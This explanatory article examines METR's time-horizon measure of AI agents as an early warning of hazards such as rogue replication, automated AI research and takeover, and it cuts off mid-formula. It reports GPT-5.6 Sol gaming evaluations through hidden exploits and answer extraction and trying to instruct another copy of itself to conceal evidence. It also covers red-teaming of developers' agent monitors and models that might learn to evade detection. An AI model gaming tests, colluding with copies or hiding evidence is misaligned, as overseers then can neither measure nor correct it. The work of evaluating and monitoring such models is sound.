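# General agentic skills as an early warning of several AI hazards

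## What it means for a general skill to warn of a hazard

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. This software, called a scaffold, gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, returns the result of each action and prompts the model for the next one. Developers and outside evaluators test agents for general skills, such as completing long tasks unaided, and separately for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some evaluators also treat the general tests as an early warning of danger, reasoning that an agent able to do days of skilled work alone may be close to being able to cause several kinds of harm. The strength of that reasoning depends on what the tests measure and how the underlying abilities are related.

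A general agentic skill is an ability that an agent uses across many kinds of task. Recovering from errors, for example, would help an agent repair a web page or break into a network. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports on failed runs by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, an agent running on a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although its failures came on harder tasks.

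A hazard-specific test is designed around one kind of harm. For instance, an evaluator might describe a virus experiment that went wrong and ask the model what to change. A high score on that test is relevant to biological weapons but hardly at all to office work. But hazard-specific and general tests can overlap. METR, the non-profit where Kwa and colleagues did their work, draws its general tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a rise in its general score may partly reflect better hacking skills.

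### The time horizon

METR's general measure is the time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.

The estimate starts with people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. One of the short tasks is to pick out a shell script among four file names (3 seconds), and one of the long ones is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster (8 hours). The team recruited professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, collected more than 800 timed attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks they had only researchers' estimates. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the team converted every result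 to a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of roughly 48 minutes. Extended to longer tasks, the same curve gives that agent about a 12% chance of success on a 40-hour task.

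The logistic shape is a modelling choice, and the horizon can be defined without it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon for any rate q as the task length, in human time, at which an agent's success rate equals q, provided that the success rate falls steadily as tasks lengthen. The paper refits METR's data with a more flexible curve and finds that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

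METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an agent can run, and notes that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people used for comparison are closer to new hires than to someone who knows the project. A 50% horizon does not mean even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third.

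METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This matters for hazards because some harms, such as mass fraud, may consist of short jobs repeated many times.

Time horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. By the end of that year, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure cited in the introduction to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update put recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week.

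### Lead time, false alarms and misses

Judging a warning requires three separate dates: when the general measure crosses its warning level, when the hazard-specific test crosses its own, and when harm occurs. Suppose agents' time horizon crosses its warning level in March, their score on a hacking test crosses its level in September, and a serious attack follows the next January. The time horizon then gives warning six months before the hacking test and ten months before the attack. If the hacking test had crossed its level in February instead, the time horizon would still have given ten months' warning of the attack, but anyone following the hacking test would already have been warned.

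A false alarm occurs when the general measure crosses its level but, within a period fixed beforehand, the hazard test does not cross its own level and no harm happens. Without such a period, no alarm could count as false, since the harm could still happen later. A miss occurs when the hazard test crosses its level, or harm happens, while the general measure is still below its own.

A warning is harder to check against actual harm than against a hazard test. If a developer responds to the warning by restricting the model and no attack follows, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Evaluators can run a hazard test on a model without its safeguards, so the result does not depend on how well the precautions worked. But the test is only a proxy for harm, because a model may pass it without making any attack easier.

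People also choose the warning levels. A lower level on the general measure gives earlier warning but more false alarms. Which alarm comes first therefore depends partly on where people set the level for each, and the comparison means most when they set both before seeing the scores.

Evaluation delays and jumps in capability between releases shorten the lead time further. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes much later, and skips some models altogether. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. If both warning levels fall within one jump of that size, the same model crosses both and the lead time is zero.

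### Why a skill and a hazard might rise together

A general skill and a hazard can rise together because the hazard requires the skill. An agent that copied itself to new servers and kept itself running despite attempts to stop it would have to carry out a long series of steps and recover when some failed. Kwa and colleagues list self-replication outside human control and the autonomous development of weapons of mass destruction among the highly complex actions that sufficiently capable AI could perform.

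A general skill and a hazardous one can also rise together because larger or better training improves both. A developer who trains a bigger model on more text may make it better at both programming and virology, although neither skill requires the other.

The link may also be a coincidence of timing. METR's horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, so it will correlate with almost anything else that grew over those years, including the number of people who use chatbots.

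A general skill gives the best-supported warning when the hazard depends on it, because the hazard then cannot arrive before the skill does, whatever the training method. If the skill and the hazardous ability only share a cause, the skill supports a forecast only while training keeps raising both. That stops when a developer changes one of them alone, for example by removing virology papers from the training data or by adding practice in finding software flaws. How closely skills in different domains move together has to be measured. If the two have risen together by coincidence, the skill supports no warning, however strong the past correlation looks.

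When general skill and a hazard score rise together, the correlation doesn't show whether the hazard depends on the skill or both have a shared cause, but an experiment might. Evaluators could limit one model's tools or the number of steps it may take. If its hazard score falls as its ability to finish long tasks falls, the hazard, at least as the test measures it, depends on that ability. If a developer filters the training data and the hazard score drops while the time horizon stays the same, a shared cause more likely explains the earlier correlation.

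### Ruling out and ruling in

If a hazard requires a skill, an agent without that skill cannot pose the hazard. An agent with the skill may not pose it either. For example, an agent able to work for the equivalent of a week may still lack the money, access or specialist knowledge that a particular harm requires, and it may never attempt the harm. Failing a test of a necessary skill is therefore evidence against the hazard, and METR has used low task-length scores this way in its risk reports. If an agent passes, a hazard-specific test is needed.

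A model's lack of a general skill is reassuring only if the skill is necessary for every version of the hazard, including those in which a person does part of the work. For example, an agent carrying out a months-long attack alone may need the ability to complete long tasks, but a model that only answers occasional short questions from a criminal who plans and carries out the attack does not.

The evaluators must also have brought out what the model can do, which they call elicitation, because a weak scaffold makes a model look safer than it is. METR (2026) found a small effect from changing the testing software. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with one set of software and 78 minutes with another, and the gap almost vanished on the enlarged suite of tasks.

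A careful rule-out needs a horizon well below the length of the dangerous task. On the curve above, an agent with a 4-hour horizon still has about one chance in eight of completing a 40-hour task. That success rate is useless to an employer, but an attacker who can try many targets and needs only one success might accept it. Repeated attempts do not help, however, on tasks the agent always fails.

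Rule-out tests also stop being useful once agents pass them. METR's suite was running short of difficult tasks by early 2026, and in May METR warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### How much warning

Where a hazard does need a long horizon, the growth trend turns the remaining gap into a waiting time. If the horizon is h today and doubles every D months, after m months it is h × 2^(m/D). Setting this equal to H, the horizon the hazard needs, and solving for m gives:

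warning time = D × log2(H/h)

If h = 4 hours and H = 40 hours, the ratio is 10, or about 3.3 doublings. With a doubling time D of 4 months, the warning time is about 13 months, and with a D of 7 months it is about 23 months. Both values of D have support. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. In its January 2026 revision, METR found 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but 131 days for models since 2023. The warning time therefore differs by about ten months depending on how much history the analyst includes.

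Later results allow a rough check of the two rates. In December 2025, METR published a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5. Reaching a 40-hour work week from there takes about three doublings, which is 12 months if the horizon doubles every four months (D = 4) and 21 months if it doubles every seven (D = 7). METR reported a work-week horizon eleven months after the Opus 4.5 figure, which is closer to the faster rate. However, METR had changed its tasks in between, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

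The current horizon is less certain than its growth rate. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If H is 40 hours and D = 4, a horizon of 5.3 hours leaves almost a year of warning, while an agent with a horizon of 66 hours has already passed H. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would change the warning by about five months at D = 4. The error would cancel if analysts measured H by timing the same sort of people on the dangerous task.

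H is the least certain number, because estimating it requires knowing how the dangerous work compares with METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the work their models do inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at D = 4, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing more slowly than the extrapolations. If a hazard involves similarly messy work, a warning based on METR's scale could come years too early. A hazard whose steps have a clear test of success, such as whether attack code runs, may be more like METR's tasks.

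This arithmetic is meaningless for a hazard that does not depend on h, such as faked photographs of politicians. A person with an image generator can make one in a minute, and the harm depends on how real the picture looks and how far it spreads. An analyst can still choose a value for H. With h = 4 hours and D = 4, H = 10 hours gives a warning time of 5 months and H = 100 hours gives 19, but nothing about faked photographs is a reason to prefer either value. Setting H to one minute, the time the job takes, gives a date 32 months in the past, whether the pictures are crude or flawless.

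## METR's use of one task-length score to rule out several dangers

In March 2024 METR published an example protocol, the first detailed proposal for judging several dangers from one score on general tasks. It concerns AI systems that could do serious harm from start to finish without waiting for people. Such a system need not have harmful goals of its own, since a criminal could steal a model and direct it. METR wanted an evaluation that a small team could run in about a month for a few million dollars. It also wanted a continuous score, so a developer could see how far a model was from a threshold and forecast when later models would reach it.

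### The 2024 protocol

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by the time they take people. Level 0 holds tasks of one to four minutes. Each level after that holds tasks four times as long, up to Level 6, which runs from 64 to 256 hours. An evaluator averages an agent's success rates within each level, adds up the seven averages to get L, and converts the total to hours:

H = 4^L / 60

Suppose an agent always succeeds on Levels 0, 1 and 2 and always fails above them. Then L = 3, and H is 4^3 = 64 minutes, the task length at which Level 3 starts. For an agent with less consistent results, H is the length at which its failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. METR replaced this rule with a fitted curve in 2025, but both methods reduce an agent's results to one task length.

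METR illustrated the rule with invented agents. The table gives the success rates of two of them, here called A and B.

| Time the task takes a person | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours (week-long) | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours (month-long) | 0% | 20% |
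| L | 3.34 | 3.7 |
| H | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

The rates give A a score of 4^3.34, or about 103 minutes (1.7 hours), and B a score of 4^3.7, or about 169 minutes (2.8 hours). B is less reliable than A on tasks of four minutes to an hour, but it completes a fifth of the month-long tasks, while A completes none. The scores alone don't show this difference and make B look like a slightly stronger version of A. METR's example of a month-long task is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. An agent that could do this one time in five would be dangerous however often it failed at ten-minute jobs. Yet B's successes on month-long tasks add only 0.2 to L, which multiplies H by 4^0.2, or about 1.3. If B failed all of these tasks, its score would still be 2.1 hours.

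Very different agents can also have the same score. An agent that completed every task of under an hour, 70% of those lasting one to four hours and none that took longer would have L = 3.7, the same as B.

METR says in a footnote that the evaluator should treat a profile like B's as a red flag and assume the total is misleading. A low score therefore rules out danger only if someone has also checked that success falls steadily as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian similarly suggest reading the newer horizons alongside diagnostic plots. In 2024 METR had little data for such a check at the top of the range, because its suite had only one or two tasks in Levels 5 and 6.

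Averaging success rates also suits some hazards better than others. METR's tasks were mostly routine jobs that an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that succeeds at each job 90% of the time completes a chain of 24 jobs in about 8% of attempts, and one that succeeds 10% of the time almost never does. With a biological weapon, one success among many parallel attempts could be enough. METR wrote that such tasks would need different scoring, perhaps with ten times the computing budget, and it mostly left them out.

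The protocol proposes only one threshold, a horizon of one hour, which METR called very conservative. If a model scored below this, METR thought its developer was unlikely to run more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe by keeping the model's weights, using or releasing the model, or training a successor with up to four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). If a model scored higher, METR expected the right response would often be to pause and build more thorough, better-targeted tests.

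Models exceeded the one-hour bound in about a year. On the scale METR introduced in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, and o3, which METR added that April, had one well over an hour.

The protocol also lists harms that it would not catch at any score. A model with superhuman ability in one narrow field of science might help someone create a new kind of weapon. A model that only gave advice might let many more people engineer a pandemic. The protocol also lists convincing deepfakes, the spread of stereotypes and the entrenchment of existing moral views. Elsewhere METR adds a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but poor with computers, and one that knows no software engineering but excels at everything else. METR worked on general tasks first because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be fairly general.

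### From one horizon to two dangers

METR used the newer, curve-based horizon to assess OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 (2 hours 17 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November (2 hours 42 minutes). Both times it cited the horizon as evidence against two dangers that it regards as precursors of an AI takeover. One is automated AI research, in which AI makes researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise causes a very rapid rise in capabilities. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people and keep those resources despite attempts to shut the systems down.

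The August conclusion covered GPT-5 and further "incremental" development, which METR defined as an improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR acknowledged in its November report that such a definition is circular. A finding that the next models will be safe if they are only a little better does not show when models will be much better. METR therefore made a forecast for the next six months instead.

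METR began by checking that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend, because the forecast assumed that past growth would continue. The 95% interval for the model's horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and the central estimate fell between what four-month and seven-month doubling times would predict. Other evidence also pointed to a mild improvement. METR asked the model to build a program that says when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game, projects that METR thought would each take a programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had.

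To extrapolate, METR resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a plausible horizon for the model and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR projected every combination forward, starting 60 days before the release in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Measured in doublings, roughly half of the rise from 2 hours 42 minutes reflects uncertainty about the starting point, and the rest is growth. METR judged that most other reasonable extrapolations would also stay below 20 hours, so it used that as its ceiling. It wrote that confidential information from OpenAI supported this figure, so outside readers can check only part of the reasoning.

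Finally, METR compared a 20-hour horizon with what each danger requires. An agent with that horizon would still fail more than half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than one in five day-long tasks.

For automated research, METR reasoned that a tenfold speed-up requires agents to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. If agents fail one day-long task in five, an engineer has to review, correct and understand their code, which probably takes more than 10% of the time the engineer would need to write it. If it takes 15%, the engineer can work at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times faster, however quickly the agent works.

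To rule out rogue replication, METR argued that fraud-prevention teams and law enforcement would be trying to find the agent, so it would have to be reliable at operations much more complex than the test tasks.

METR also considered how agents performed in practice. Earlier agents could solve hour-long coding problems but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early-2025 study of experienced open-source developers, AI tools improved productivity little or not at all, although agents at the time had horizons of about an hour. METR concluded that test results were more likely to overstate than understate what agents could do in real use, and treated the horizon as an upper bound.

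METR did not measure how long a time horizon either danger requires. It judged 20 hours too short by reasoning about code review in the case of research and about pursuit by investigators in the case of replication. Both arguments use the 20-hour figure and assume that unreliable agents cannot do complex work unsupervised, but one could fail while the other held. For example, if developers could check code in 2% of the time it takes to write, the argument about research would weaken and the one about replication would be unaffected.

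Using one score for several dangers saved METR a great deal of work. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the later version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Separate tests of earning money, renting servers, evading fraud checks and running AI experiments would have been hard to fit into those ten days.

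That speed depended on trusting OpenAI. The company told METR that it had not suppressed the relevant capabilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that the results matched what it expected from the amount of training compute. METR did not verify these statements. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report, although METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. METR says in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident in the GPT-5 results, and warns that extending the approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

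METR did not apply the argument to misuse by people, chemical and biological weapons, or persuasion. It also left out sabotage by an AI system inside its own developer, which it had assessed for GPT-5. METR had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer. According to METR, sabotage could contribute to a takeover without either precursor, so the horizon did not cover even all the risks METR chose it for.

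### The forecast and the models that followed

OpenAI's models stayed well below the projected worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes, with the highest score at about half that. Wikipedia's *METR* lists 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex, both added to METR's chart in February 2026. In April, GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 hours under METR's usual rules, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. A 97.5th-percentile forecast should nearly always exceed the outcome, so these results are consistent with METR's method but are not a strong test of it.

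Anthropic's models came closer to the limit and then passed it. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task length at 14 hours 30 minutes, above the worst case it had projected for OpenAI. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, below the worst case. In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's task length at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

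The forecast covered OpenAI's models only, so none of this refutes it. But automated research or rogue replication could begin at any developer, so the relevant horizon is the longest of any developer's model. Anyone using METR's figure as a limit for the whole industry would have seen a model exceed it within six months. The interval for Mythos Preview also extends far beyond 20 hours, so METR could no longer use the measurement to show that the leading model was below METR's ceiling.

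The comparison is complicated because METR made the forecast with its original tasks but measured the later models with Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged suite it introduced in January 2026. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher on the new suite, at 214 minutes instead of 138, while its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 11% higher. If the projected worst case rose by similar percentages, it would be 15 to 21 hours on the new scale. OpenAI's models would be even further below it, and the central estimate for Mythos Preview might be below it too. The 2024 protocol gave each level a fixed weight partly so that METR could add tasks without resetting every threshold. With the newer method, a threshold in hours needs revision whenever the tasks change.

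### Too few long tasks

In November 2025, METR saw that it was approaching the limit of what its tasks could measure. To estimate the longest horizon they could register, it imagined a composite agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven possibly faulty tasks. METR cautioned that these figures were too high for any real agent allowed one attempt, because the composite combined each agent's luckiest results. METR's worst-case forecast for April 2026 was in the same range, so in that case agents would reach about the point where the tasks could no longer distinguish between them.

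According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty in models' horizons. For Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler found that including people's failed attempts along with their successful ones raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

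Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR runs each task six times, which gives 30 results for these 5 tasks. But an agent often gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, so the 30 results can provide little more information than 5 would.

In a rough calculation, solving one more long task can roughly triple an agent's estimated 50% horizon. The calculation assumes a logistic curve with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, and that each of the five longest tasks takes 16 hours. If an agent solves three of them, a curve through that point gives a 50% horizon of about 26 hours. If it solves four, the horizon is 80 hours. Shorter tasks dampen this effect in the real fit, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent can do a week of work.

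Cheating made the estimates even less stable. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Reviewers normally mark such runs as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they confirmed 14 cases in 385 runs, and marking these as failures cut the horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the choice of whether to count cheating runs as failures changed the result by a factor of more than twenty. The last column of the table converts each difference into months of progress, assuming that horizons double every four months.

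| Model and date of result | Horizon, cheating counted as failure | Horizon, cheating counted as success | Difference in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | about 2.75 hours | 3.8 hours | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 18 |

METR also tried discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, which left no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of the model.

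There are good objections to every treatment. Counting a run as a success when the model read a hidden answer overstates its ability, because the model has not shown that it could have worked the answer out. But the model might have managed the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, in which case counting the run as a failure understates its ability. That is the more dangerous mistake when the score is used to rule out hazards. Some of the cheating also involved skills that matter to the hazards. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal parts of a secret test suite, and in another task extracted source code that contained the expected answer. An agent trying to stay online against its owner's wishes could use the same skills, but under METR's standard rule those runs count only as failures to finish a programming task.

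METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can raise or lower the cheating rate, so the rate may reflect the test as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold.

Anyone relying on METR's public chart for early warning had no new readings for about five months in 2026, although developers kept releasing models. When Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took figures from METR's data file on 6 October, the last logged update was from 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview. METR listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time-horizon estimate, and explained that it publishes one only when it is confident in it.

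### What METR used when the horizon failed

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, from which it inferred that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones.

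METR's reasoning in June 2026 was weaker than in November 2025. In November, METR measured the model, found it on trend and then extrapolated. In June, it used the trend to help decide how capable the model was, although the measurement should have been able to detect, among other things, a model that had jumped ahead of the trend. OpenAI's benchmark scores gave some independent support, but they came from the company under evaluation.

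METR also took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents, which the company then shared. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. In some of the reported incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR therefore warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This evidence is about the model's propensities and OpenAI's oversight, which a time horizon does not measure.

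In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure specifically for AI research. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents at improving something. To find it, an evaluator plots the performance of people and of agents against total spending, which includes labour, the agents' running costs and the computing power for experiments. The horizon is where the two curves cross. METR illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If agents made such gains more cheaply than people up to a budget of $50,000, and people made them more cheaply beyond it, the expenditure horizon would be $50,000.

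The idea goes back to the 2024 protocol, where METR suggested comparing people's and models' performance at a given price. Its purpose is narrower than a time horizon's, though, because an agent's ability to speed up language model training is weak evidence of whether it could hide from investigators.

For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested capabilities with five tasks over ten business days. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR set out to assess two main claims: that Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Neither claim concerned rogue replication, the other danger that METR had judged from the time horizon in 2025.

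The second claim is about a company's recent history, so no test of the finished model can settle it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concluded that the model was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. It also reported that internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development, and described external testing as consistent with these findings. METR itself noted that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

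By November METR had built longer tasks and could report horizons again. It also added tasks that a program cannot score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is harder for work such as choosing a research direction.

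If fully automating research requires good judgement about what to study, these results are evidence that a model could not do it, even with a horizon of a working week. They are not evidence against partial automation, in which people choose the direction and agents do the engineering. Kinniment and colleagues presented the whole update as evidence about AI research and development, a narrower purpose than METR gave the horizon in 2025.

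METR now recommends a broader assessment of the risk of losing control of AI. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides this assessment into three analyses. One covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing signs of worse behaviour. Another covers whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third covers how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

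Capability tests on a finished model cannot provide most of this evidence, so METR has been looking inside the companies. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, along with a review of Anthropic's risk report.

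Anthropic opened much of its research process to METR's evaluators for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they saw data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and that they interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can recalculate METR's time horizons because METR publishes the data and analysis code behind them, but they cannot reproduce conclusions that depend on the redacted material.

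## Whether AI skills rise together across domains

METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. Using them to warn of danger in another domain assumes that skill in that domain rises with skill at software. METR has compared time horizons across several domains, and the research group Epoch AI has studied how closely models' scores on different benchmarks correlate.

### Time horizons outside software

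METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extends the measure to nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, programming puzzles and tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. METR combined publicly available scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people. Some of those estimates are rough. For one set of contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For the programming puzzles, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, because similar ones had taken him about that long when he was preparing for job interviews.

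If a benchmark has separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR can fit both the horizon and the steepness of the curve, β. Often only an overall percentage is public, which is not enough to estimate both. METR then assumes the average β from its own tasks, about 0.6 per doubling of task length, and finds the horizon that would produce the overall score. The assumption matters most when a model scores far from 50%. For example, if every task on a benchmark takes people 30 minutes and a model solves 90% of them, the model's horizon is about 6 hours 20 minutes with a β of 0.6, but under 2 hours with a β of 1.2. The programming puzzles have a β well above 0.6, and METR found that assuming the average overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini on them.

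In science questions, mathematics contests and software, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. For computer use through a screen or web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, roughly a minute or two, but grew at a similar rate.

Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly. METR counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success at a one-hour task, and on that measure the horizon doubled about every 20 months. This figure covers only Tesla, and METR thought Waymo, a competitor, was probably far ahead.

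The method failed for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short clip. METR left video out of its main comparison.

None of these benchmarks tests a hazard directly. METR listed two that do, CVE-Bench and ProtocolQA, as possible additions, but neither yet had data on how long its tasks take humans. In CVE-Bench, agents exploit known flaws in web applications, while ProtocolQA asks about laboratory procedures. Other researchers have since estimated time horizons for cyberattacks. METR also warned that people may tend to build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look more uniform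 than it is.

### Growth rates and levels

Software and computer use had similar growth rates but very different levels, and METR estimated that computer use ran about two years behind. An early warning depends on the similar growth rates. If the horizon in a hazard domain were always one-fiftieth of the software horizon, it would reach any given length about 5.6 doublings later (log2(50) ≈ 5.6), or 23 months with a doubling time of four months. Someone who knew the size of this gap could use the software horizon to forecast the hazard horizon nearly two years ahead. If the two domains also had the same level, they would reach each horizon at the same time and software would give no warning.

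The forecast fails if the growth rates differ. If the hazard horizon doubled every two months, it would reach today's software level in 11 months instead of 23.

A gap can also close suddenly. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures on its computer-use benchmark and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Better clicking alone might bring computer-use skills much closer to software skills within one or two releases. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up or stall. Skills that look alike to people can also develop many years apart. Computers surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016.

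Evaluators therefore have to measure AI skills in the hazard domain at least once to learn the size of the gap, and again later to see whether it is changing.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A time horizon requires tasks that someone has timed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs only benchmark scores. Its method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

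score = σ(α × (C − D))

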